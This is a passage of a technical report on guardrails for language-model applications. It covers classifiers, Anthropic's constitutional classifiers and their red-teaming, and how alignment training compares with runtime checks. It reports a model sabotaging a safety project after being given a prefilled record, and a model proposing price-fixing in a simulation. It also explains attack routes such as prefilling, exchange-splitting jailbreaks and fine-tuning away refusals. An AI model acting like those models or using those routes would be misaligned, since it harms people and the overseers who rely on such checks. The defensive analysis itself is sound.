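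For questions without a source document, the hallucination check generates several answers and prompts the model to judge whether they agree. The software uses temperature 1 for the answers, so that they vary, and temperature 0 for the comparison. The test had only 20 questions, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established, so each was worth five percentage points. Rebedea and colleagues give the gain for gpt-3.5-turbo as 30 points in one place and 25 in another, a difference of one question.

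Moderation puts two questions to a language model. The first, before generation, is whether the user's instruction would make a language model break moderation policies. The second, after generation, is whether the output is legal, ethical and not harmful to any person. The published code for the output check searches the model's reply for the letters "no" and treats the output as disallowed if it finds them. The reply "Yes, nothing here is harmful" would therefore block a harmless output, even with the search working as written, because "nothing" contains "no".

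Rebedea and colleagues ran the evaluation on 100 prompts with the highest harmfulness rating from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, and 100 genuine requests for help from another dataset. They counted a prompt as blocked if the model declined to answer or a check stopped it.

| Model | Moderation checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
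| text-davinci-003 | Input only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Input and output | Close to 99% | 2% |

The same two checks added 73 points to one model and about six to the other, so a supplier's claim about what its filter blocks means little unless it names the underlying model. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced both models. The sample was also small. With 100 prompts, a gain of about six points represents about six prompts. The harmful prompts came from a dataset older than the toolkit, so they weren't designed to get past these checks.

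### The toolkit in 2026

NeMo Guardrails has since become a broader collection of checks, with scripts optional. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026) dates version 0.22.0 to 22 May 2026. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version describe a separate engine for input and output checks, which can check an answer while the application is still displaying it. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output checks are the most common, but the toolkit also covers retrieved documents, dialogue and tool calls.

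NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* offers ready-made checks that use trained safety models, outside services or self-check prompts. The self-check prompts derive from the 2023 questions, and NVIDIA recommends its examples only as a starting point. Red Hat's sample prompt for user messages lists ten conditions, including no abusive language, no code and no sensitive or personal information, followed by the question of whether to block the message. A "yes" doesn't show which condition the message broke. Read literally, the condition on personal information would stop a bank customer from giving their own account number.

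Developers can add the toolkit to an existing application without rewriting it. For example, Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, places it as a proxy in front of an agent to inspect requests. Without guardrails, Etikala warns, a bank's agent might explain cheque fraud or help a customer bake a chocolate cake. Red Hat notes that routing everything through the toolkit may change or drop parts of the request and the response. For applications that use tools, it suggests calling the model and the checks separately.

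### Responses to a violation

A developer also has to decide what the application does when a check finds a violation. The same detector can support several responses. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, for example, lists one check that masks personal data in a user's message and another that blocks the message. There are seven common responses.

| Response | What the application does | When it fits |
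|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops the request or answer and shows a refusal | Nothing in the text is worth keeping, as with directions for laundering money |
| Redact | Removes or masks the offending part | The check can locate that part and the rest is useful, as with a card number |
| Rewrite | Has a model reword the text | The problem runs through the whole answer, as with a sales pitch for the equity fund |
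| Retry | Generates the answer again, often with an error message in the prompt | The fault is easy to describe and may not recur, as with a malformed record |
| Fall back | Uses another model or a prepared answer | A safe alternative exists, such as a link to the fund's official page |
| Ask a person | Holds the text or action until an employee decides | Cases are rare and mistakes are costly, as with a large refund |
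| Log | Lets the text through and keeps a record | The check is new, or a violation does little harm |

The choice depends partly on how much detail the check returns. The card-number check returns the exact position of the match, so the code can replace the first 12 digits and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. If the match was actually a payment reference, the customer loses only those digits. If a language model does the check and returns only "yes", the application needs another step to find the text before it can redact it.

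How an application handles a failed check should also depend on how reliable the check is. In Rebedea and colleagues' sample scripts, the assistant replaces an answer that fails the fact-checking test with a statement that it doesn't know, but keeps an answer that fails the hallucination test and adds a warning that it may be wrong. This difference is sensible because a conflict with a source document is better evidence of an error than disagreement between several attempts at an answer. A rewritten answer needs to be checked again, because the model that rewrites it can also make mistakes.

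When a check is imperfect, retrying can let more bad answers through, because each retry gives the model another chance to produce a violation that the check misses. Suppose half of the drafts on some subject break a policy, and the check misses one in ten of those but never flags a good draft. If the application blocks every flagged draft, 5 per cent of requests end with a bad answer, 50 per cent with a good one and 45 per cent with a refusal. If it instead retries until a draft passes, there are no refusals, but the share of bad answers rises to 5/55, or about 9 per cent. A schema validator doesn't have this problem, because it never passes a record that breaks the schema.

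## Classifiers that judge requests and answers

Patterns can't enforce the bank's rule against investment advice, because an answer that recommends the equity fund and one that explains it can contain almost the same words. Developers usually use a classifier instead, which is a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories or score them. Unlike the yes-or-no verdict of NeMo's self-check prompts, a score shows how clear-cut a case is, so the bank can choose the score at which it blocks an answer.

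### From a score to an action

In August 2026 the French AI company Mistral released a small open classifier called Shieldstral. The application's code gives it a text and a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this text recommend a particular investment?" The software ignores Shieldstral's scores for every possible next token except "yes" and "no". It then turns these two scores, z_yes and z_no, into a number between 0 and 1, using a formula from *Shieldstral* (2026):

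s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the draft answer is "Many people in your position keep some savings in the equity fund". If "yes" scores 3 and "no" scores 1, then s is 0.88, which the application compares with a threshold. At Mistral's threshold of 0.5, the check flags the draft, but at 0.9 the customer would see it. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless answers.

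Choosing the threshold is a separate step from training the classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point more refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The bank could do the same with a month of its own conversations. It could also set two thresholds, for example adding a warning to answers that score above 0.5 and blocking those above 0.9.

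A score of 0.88 means an 88 per cent chance of a violation only if the classifier is calibrated, that is, if about 88 per cent of the texts with that score break the policy. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the scores as calibrated, but a classifier that is calibrated on public test data may not be calibrated on a bank's conversations. The bank has to label some of its own conversations to find out.

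### Built-in categories

Early classifiers for language models had their categories built in. To make this kind of classifier, developers fix a list of harms, collect examples of each, and train the model to recognise them. Sharma and colleagues cite two examples from 2023, Meta's Llama Guard and the work behind OpenAI's moderation service. The OpenAI work emphasised label quality and used active learning, a method for choosing which examples people should label next.

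Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a more recent example. OVHcloud's *Safety first* lists Qwen3Guard's categories, which include violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, politically sensitive topics and copyright violation. None of them covers investment advice. The personal information category is too broad for a bank, because it includes financial details and the bank's assistant has to discuss customers' own accounts with them.

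Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial". The developer decides whether to treat controversial texts as violations, which works like a threshold with only two settings. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* compares several classifiers and reports Qwen3Guard's average result across both settings.

Built-in categories are convenient for a developer who wants protection against widely recognised harms and has no examples of their own. But a bank that wants to add a category such as "recommends an investment" normally has to collect examples and retrain the classifier.

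### Policies supplied at run time

Newer classifiers take the policy as input, so the developer can change it without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models of this type, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a written policy and a text to classify, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the models handle only text, and developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

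The gpt-oss-safeguard models derive from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that OpenAI trained the tool to label texts under a policy and rewarded consistent judgements. This lets OpenAI update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. Because the policy is text in a prompt, its wording affects the verdicts. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for products that teenagers use.

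Developers usually compare classifiers by their F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really break the policy, and recall is the share of violating texts that the classifier flags. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

OpenAI reports that both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard have an F1 score of 82.9 per cent on its 2022 moderation test set. The general-purpose models they are based on scored 80.4 per cent (120 billion parameters) and 78.7 per cent (20 billion), so the extra training helped the smaller model more. OpenAI warns that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and need a lot of computing power.

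Shieldstral avoids most of that overhead. It has 3 billion parameters, fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and produces one token instead of a chain of reasoning. Its input includes the question, the text, and a field for the context and required strictness. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) presents a demonstration in which a public support assistant and an internal security-research assistant share one Shieldstral model but have separate policies. A request to plan a simulated attack on a training lab could then pass the check in the research assistant but fail it in the public one.

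Mistral mainly had to make the model answer the specific question instead of reacting to anything harmful. A classifier that learned only to separate safe from unsafe text would answer "yes" to a question about violence when the text was about fraud. The training data therefore pairs the same text with different questions. For example, a threat to burn down a house is paired with a question about physical violence, for which the right answer is "yes", and with one about a closely related category it doesn't fit, for which the right answer is "no". Mistral used a language model to write 4.4 million such examples and combined them with 45.2 million from public text datasets and 4.5 million that include images.

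The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the average F1 scores from Mistral's tests on text:

| Classifier | Parameters | Source of the policy in the test | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Question at run time | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | Written policy at run time | 84.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Built-in categories | 84.0% |
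| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | Default categories | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Built-in categories | 69.1% |

The top four models have such close averages that the average is a weak reason to choose between them, and their strengths differ. On one multilingual set of prompts, Shieldstral scored 70.3 per cent and gpt-oss-safeguard 83.9, but on one set of answers Shieldstral scored 87.2 and gpt-oss-safeguard 75.2. For a bank with its own rules, the most relevant test is probably the one with categories that Mistral designed separately from the training data. On that test, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1 per cent and Shieldstral 91.3. Mistral ran all these tests itself, and it warns that disguised text and very long documents make Shieldstral less reliable.

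Another way to add a policy is to attach a small classifier to a larger model. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a family of open models that detect threats to agents, such as prompt injection and the misuse of tools. The large model processes the text once and turns it into a list of numbers. Small classifiers called heads each use those numbers to score one area of risk. Developers can add a risk by training another head, without changing the large model. A verdict takes 45 to 57 milliseconds, and the developers report staying within their time limit even with tens of thousands of heads. However, each new head needs labelled examples, which a written policy does not.

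All three approaches are in use in late 2026. Mistral (2026) offers Shieldstral, one of the newest guard models, and a hosted service, Mistral Moderation 2, which handles long conversations and detects jailbreaks. Help Net Security calls Llama Guard 3, an older model, the most widely downloaded content-safety model. A bank with few examples could start with a written policy, use it to find violations in its own traffic, and train a dedicated classifier once employees had checked enough of the labels.

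### Judging an answer while it streams

Many applications display an answer as the model generates it. A check that waits for the full text either delays the display or finishes after the user has read the answer. Streaming classifiers check the text during generation. Qwen (2025) released one, Qwen3Guard, under the title "Real-time Safety for Your Token Stream", and Sharma and colleagues describe their own in detail.

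One output classifier is a language model with an extra component that computes a score after every token. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the part written so far. If the score exceeds a set threshold at any token, the application stops the answer. The classifier reuses its intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for each new token.

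Once the application stops an answer, it can't reverse the decision if the next sentence turns out to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues account for this in training. The classifier first learns from its separate score at each token, then training gradually shifts to the highest score so far, because a single high score is enough to end an answer in real use.

A streaming check can still act too late. Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and, where the output classifier had stopped an answer, kept only the text before that point. A language model then assessed the results. In 117 cases, or 1.17 per cent of the attempts, the visible text was already harmful. The code around the classifier can also fail. During one test, users received up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer because of an implementation error, which at first looked like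 a successful jailbreak.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built these classifiers to stop people from using its Claude models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the vast majority of questions in a domain. These are much more dangerous than a trick that works once, because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to make a weapon.

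The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. The permitted entries teach the classifier that text about chemistry can be harmless. Sharma and colleagues found that adding them reduced false positives.

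The researchers then generated training examples from the list:

1. A language model without training to refuse wrote requests for each category, followed by harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removed refusals that had slipped in.
3. Software created variations by translating and rewording the texts and by adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. A language model wrote further attacks based on descriptions of such techniques.
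5. The researchers added ordinary harmless texts, which they had collected from contractors and not from users.

They used these examples to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can add it to the list and generate new examples, without waiting for people to collect and label real ones. The bank could use the same method, with "explains what an equity fund is" on the permitted list and "recommends buying one" on the forbidden list.

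In an automated test on chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 per cent of jailbreak attempts with its ordinary safety training and more than 95 per cent with the classifiers added. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The classifiers also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Most of this came from the input classifier, because the conversations averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and about 600 of output.

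The paper's best-known result, that more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak, comes from an earlier prototype. Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. No report answered all ten in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product. The red-teamers never attacked the later version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

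Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, about 16 per cent of attacks succeeded against a model without safety training and 14 per cent against the normal model. An input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The starting rate is low, probably because many red-teamers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers, which also made the answers less harmful. Even so, the classifiers clearly stopped many more of these attacks than safety training did.

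### Why the question and the answer belong together

An input classifier and an output classifier each see only half of the exchange, so both can miss a violation that depends on the request and the answer together. At the bank, a customer might ask, "Is the equity fund right for me?" The question is harmless because the assistant could properly reply that it can't give advice. If the assistant instead answers, "Yes, I'd do that this week," it is giving investment advice, but the answer read alone could be about ordering a new card.

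Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this gap to get past Anthropic's classifiers, though doing so usually made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, but 32.3 and 49 per cent under two of the attack methods. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

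The solution is an exchange classifier, which first assesses the user's message and then assesses the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, with the whole conversation as context. This didn't require a new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. But it replaced a smaller output classifier, so the checks used about 50 per cent more compute.

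### The cascade

To reduce this computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a screening classifier that uses less computation in front of the main one. The screening classifier reads every exchange and passes any it flags to the main classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The screening classifier can use a low threshold because its false positives take some computing time but the user never notices them.

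In the first version, the screening classifier cost about a third as much to run as the main one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If running the main classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

and the screening classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that. Further savings therefore had to come mainly from cheaper screening. The complete system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but a newer main classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The cascade and the other changes contributed less than a factor of two.

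If the screening classifier wrongly lets an exchange through, the main classifier can't catch it. Cunningham and colleagues set the screening threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from their earlier red-teaming. OpenAI also uses two stages for some dangerous subjects. Its first stage identifies the text's topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts.

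### The linear probe

The final version replaces the screening classifier with a linear probe. While the protected model generates text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. The application normally discards them after use. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

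Here ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a constant. The total inside the brackets is the raw score, z. A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give probabilities closer to 1.

The probe adds very little computation because it reads activations that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give figures for Google's open Gemma models. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly one 20,000th of the 8 billion or so needed to run the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier. Like any check on activations, however, a probe is an option only for a bank that runs the model itself.

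A single token can produce a high score by accident. To prevent such a spike from stopping an answer, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In use, they replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the application only has to store one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

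Another problem is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to produce a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them later becomes harmful. That exchange has the label 1 and the other has the label 0. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout the harmless paragraph.

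Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token a weight in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₖ), summed over all scored tokens k in the exchange

A token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as a token with −3. The probe can therefore give the harmless paragraph a low score with almost no penalty, as long as the score rises when the harmful part begins. In an exchange that stays harmless, a high score on any token gets a large weight and so a large penalty, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop an answer.

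On about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, the probe did better than the small screening classifier and nearly as well as the main one. It worked best when it combined the averaging, the weighting and activations from all layers, which reduced the attack success rate to about 1.4 per cent. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The two classifiers tended to rank the same exchanges as suspicious, whereas the probe's ranking differed more from theirs, so it caught some attacks they missed. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to report the results, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably matters little.

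### The complete system

The probe scores every exchange while Claude is generating the answer. If its score exceeds a threshold, the application also runs a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

For example, if the probe's raw score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 44 per cent. The classifier's score for "harmless" outweighs the probe's weaker score for "harmful". If the classifier had returned 0 instead, the final score would be 1.1 and the probability 75 per cent.

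From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier. The complete system flagged 0.05 per cent, so 50 in every 100,000 exchanges would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries, so some of the flagged queries may have been real violations.

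Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant an attack that got the model to answer all eight.

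### How strong the evidence is

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The first row is their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| System | Protected model | High-risk finds | Attempts | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Queries refused | Cost relative to the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
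| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The trend in the find rate is encouraging, but it is based on very few finds. At the 2025 design's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Assuming that finds occur independently, they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The difference between the cascade and the final system could easily be chance, since red-teamers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities at the cascade's rate and they found one.

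The tests also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave the red-teamers sample questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The protected models were different too, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier results showed that a system's resistance depends mostly on its classifiers.

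Anthropic also designed the tests, ran them and counted the results. Cunningham and colleagues thank British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions, but don't report those results separately. They mention that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers. The result "no universal jailbreak" therefore describes only what a particular group of people found in a limited time.

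The evidence on refusals and cost is stronger because it comes from large volumes of traffic, but both figures are easy to misread. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. Their rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement didn't come from the new architecture. The exchange classifier and the cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system. The ICLR version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives 0.036 per cent for its "production-grade" system because it uses that name for the cascade without probes.

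The cost column compares each system with the 2025 classifiers, not with the protected model. The final system costs 3.5 per cent as much as those classifiers. Anthropic says it adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude, based on traffic to Claude Opus 4. This fits the earlier figure reasonably well, since 3.5 per cent of the 2025 classifiers' 23.7 per cent overhead is 0.8 per cent.

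## Guardrails and alignment training

Claude models refuse most direct requests for help with weapons because alignment training made refusal the likely answer. Anthropic's classifiers are a second defence against the same requests. A developer who wants to enforce a rule can often either train the model further or add a check around it.

### Five differences

| | Alignment training | Guardrail |
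|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights, and with them the probability of every answer | The path that a request or an answer takes |
| Who can change it, and how fast | Whoever holds the weights and can pay for training, usually in days to months | Whoever runs the application or the service, often in minutes to days |
| Unforeseen cases | May extend to situations unlike the training examples, but unpredictably | Covers what the policy names and the check can recognise |
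| Failure | The forbidden text appears and looks like any other answer | A miss leaves the model's training as the remaining defence, and a false positive blocks harmless use |
| A copy of the weights | Carries the trained behaviour, which further training can weaken | Leaves the guardrail behind |

A bank that rents a model can't retrain it, but it can add a runtime check in an afternoon. Speed matters to the model's developer too. Anthropic updated a biology classifier on 6 August 2026 in its own apps and on its own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Until those services had the update, the same question to the same model could get different verdicts depending on which service a customer used.

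Training covers more situations than a classifier, but it is hard to predict how many more. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that the training examples are a sparse sample of an almost unlimited range of conversations, so the assurance they give is statistical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on pre-launch tests, gives an example. The testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business in competition with other models. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, although in its reasoning it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure, so its training had extended to one kind of business crime but not to another. Its classifiers never triggered, because their policies cover other subjects, such as hacking and biology.

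The two methods also differ in how easily the bank can monitor them. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when one of Fable 5's classifiers declines a request, the response includes a refusal code and identifies the classifier. The bank can count these codes. A trained refusal is ordinary text, as is an answer to a request the model should have refused, so the bank needs another check to find either.

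### What a copy of the model contains

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Whoever runs the model then chooses the software around it, including any guardrails. The developer can publish a safety classifier with the model, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who does can delete the line of code that calls it.

Stolen weights would also come without the classifiers. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Only the security of the company's computers protects against this.

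Trained refusals remain when a model's weights are copied, but anyone who has the weights can train them further. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, but less.

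Harmless data can have this effect because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce refusals. Suppose the bank fine-tunes an open model on 10,000 good answers from its support staff. Few or none of these examples show the model declining a question, so as it learns the bank's tone, it may also become more willing to answer in general. The bank should test refusals again after any fine-tuning, even if the data was harmless. A separate classifier would be unaffected unless the bank had trained it too.

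However, trained refusal is hard to remove completely. For its tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version of its model without the safeguards against harmful requests. This version still sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

### How trained refusal works, and where it is thin

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by training it with a reward model that gives refusals high scores. Both methods make the model more likely to begin a reply with words such as "I can't help with that", without adding a separate component to determine whether it should refuse.

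Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined which tokens this training changes in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took harmful answers and compared, at each position t, the probabilities that an aligned model and its untrained base version gave to the next token. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

Dₜ = Σ P_aligned(v) × log(P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

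Both probabilities depend on the request and the answer's first t − 1 tokens. Dₜ is zero if the models agree and grows as they diverge. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Dₜ was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

They also gave base models with no safety training the first words of a refusal, and the models usually completed it. Much of what looks like learned caution is therefore ordinary text continuation after a cautious opening. This probably explains why safety training changes little beyond the start of an answer. Once the model has learned to begin with "I can't", the remaining words follow almost automatically, which leaves little error for training to correct.

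An attacker can exploit this by supplying the opening. Suppose an aligned model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts, and after "Sure" it goes on to give the harmful answer 90 per cent of the time. Ordinarily, the probability of getting a harmful answer this way is

0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

or 0.09 per cent. If the attacker can write "Sure" at the start of the model's reply, it is 90 per cent. Developers call this technique prefilling. Anyone who runs open weights can use it, because they control the whole text that the model continues.

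To make alignment less shallow, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This taught the model to recover from a bad start, and it resisted several common attacks better. They also proposed a fine-tuning method that limits how much the probabilities of the first tokens can change. Shallow alignment therefore results partly from the training data, and developers can improve it.

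Guardrails can also remove an opportunity for attack. Since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has generally not let outside users write the beginning of a reply for Claude to complete. Users can still supply earlier conversation turns that look like Claude's own, and these can affect its behavior. Anthropic found Mythos 5 more susceptible to these invented turns than Claude Opus 4.8, previously its most capable generally available model.

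The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in long research tasks. It gave models a record of work in which they appeared to have already begun sabotaging a safety project. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and 1 per cent for Opus 4.8. Without such a record, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. AISI cautions that models might never encounter such a record in real use. The test also doesn't confirm the 2024 explanation, because it involved a series of actions rather than the first few words of an answer. It does show that a model's good behaviour in a fresh conversation is weak evidence of how it will act when it appears to have already misbehaved.

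An output classifier doesn't depend on the answer's opening in the same way, because it checks the harmful text itself. This is a strong reason to combine it with alignment training.

### From refusals to safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to either comply with a request or decline it. This works badly when the same question could come from someone with good or bad intentions. For example, a customer might ask the bank's assistant how criminals split up deposits to avoid attention. The model can't find out whether the customer is a compliance trainee or a money launderer, so it risks helping a launderer if it answers fully and failing a trainee if it refuses.

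OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training that judges the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The training penalizes answers that break the content policy, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards answers within the policy for being helpful. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative also earns a reward. The model so learns to give as much help as the policy allows. It could tell the customer why banks look for split deposits and what happens to people who make them, without describing a pattern that would escape notice.

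In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5's remaining mistakes were less severe. This is plausible, because a refusal-trained model tends to answer in full when it mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, while training on safe completions teaches a model to leave out the most dangerous details even when it answers.

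A classifier that only permits or blocks can't produce such a partial answer. An application can come closer to one by sending the flagged request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two products with identical weights but different guardrails, which makes them an unusually clear illustration of what guardrails do. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had new safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had some or all of these classifiers lifted and was only for a small group of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies that defend important software.

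In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three areas that the new classifiers cover:

- cybersecurity, including finding and exploiting software flaws
- biology and chemistry, where most requests trigger the classifiers
- distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model

When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers whose software calls the model through the API get a refusal unless they have switched on this fallback. In Anthropic's early data, the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions.

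Anthropic also stated that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's, because they are the same underlying model. This is a reasonable inference about the model, but the product also includes classifiers. Most of the alignment tests used the bare Mythos 5 model, which was roughly as aligned as Opus 4.8. In a smaller set of about 440 sessions, an automated tester tried to get Fable 5 to cooperate with misuse while its classifiers were running. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible than Opus 4.8, and more than half of the transcripts included a fallback. Users of Fable 5 therefore get a mixture of two models' behaviour, which varies with what they ask.

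Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos 5 don't quite agree. According to the announcement, the model has the safeguards lifted "in some areas", and Glasswing partners get it with the cyber safeguards lifted. The developer documentation states that Mythos 5 does not include any of the classifiers. A Glasswing partner who asks about viruses may therefore still encounter a check if the announcement is right, but not if the documentation is. The announcement also describes a planned third arrangement for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry checks removed and the cyber checks in place. Readers would then learn more from a list of active checks than from the product's name.

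### False alarms

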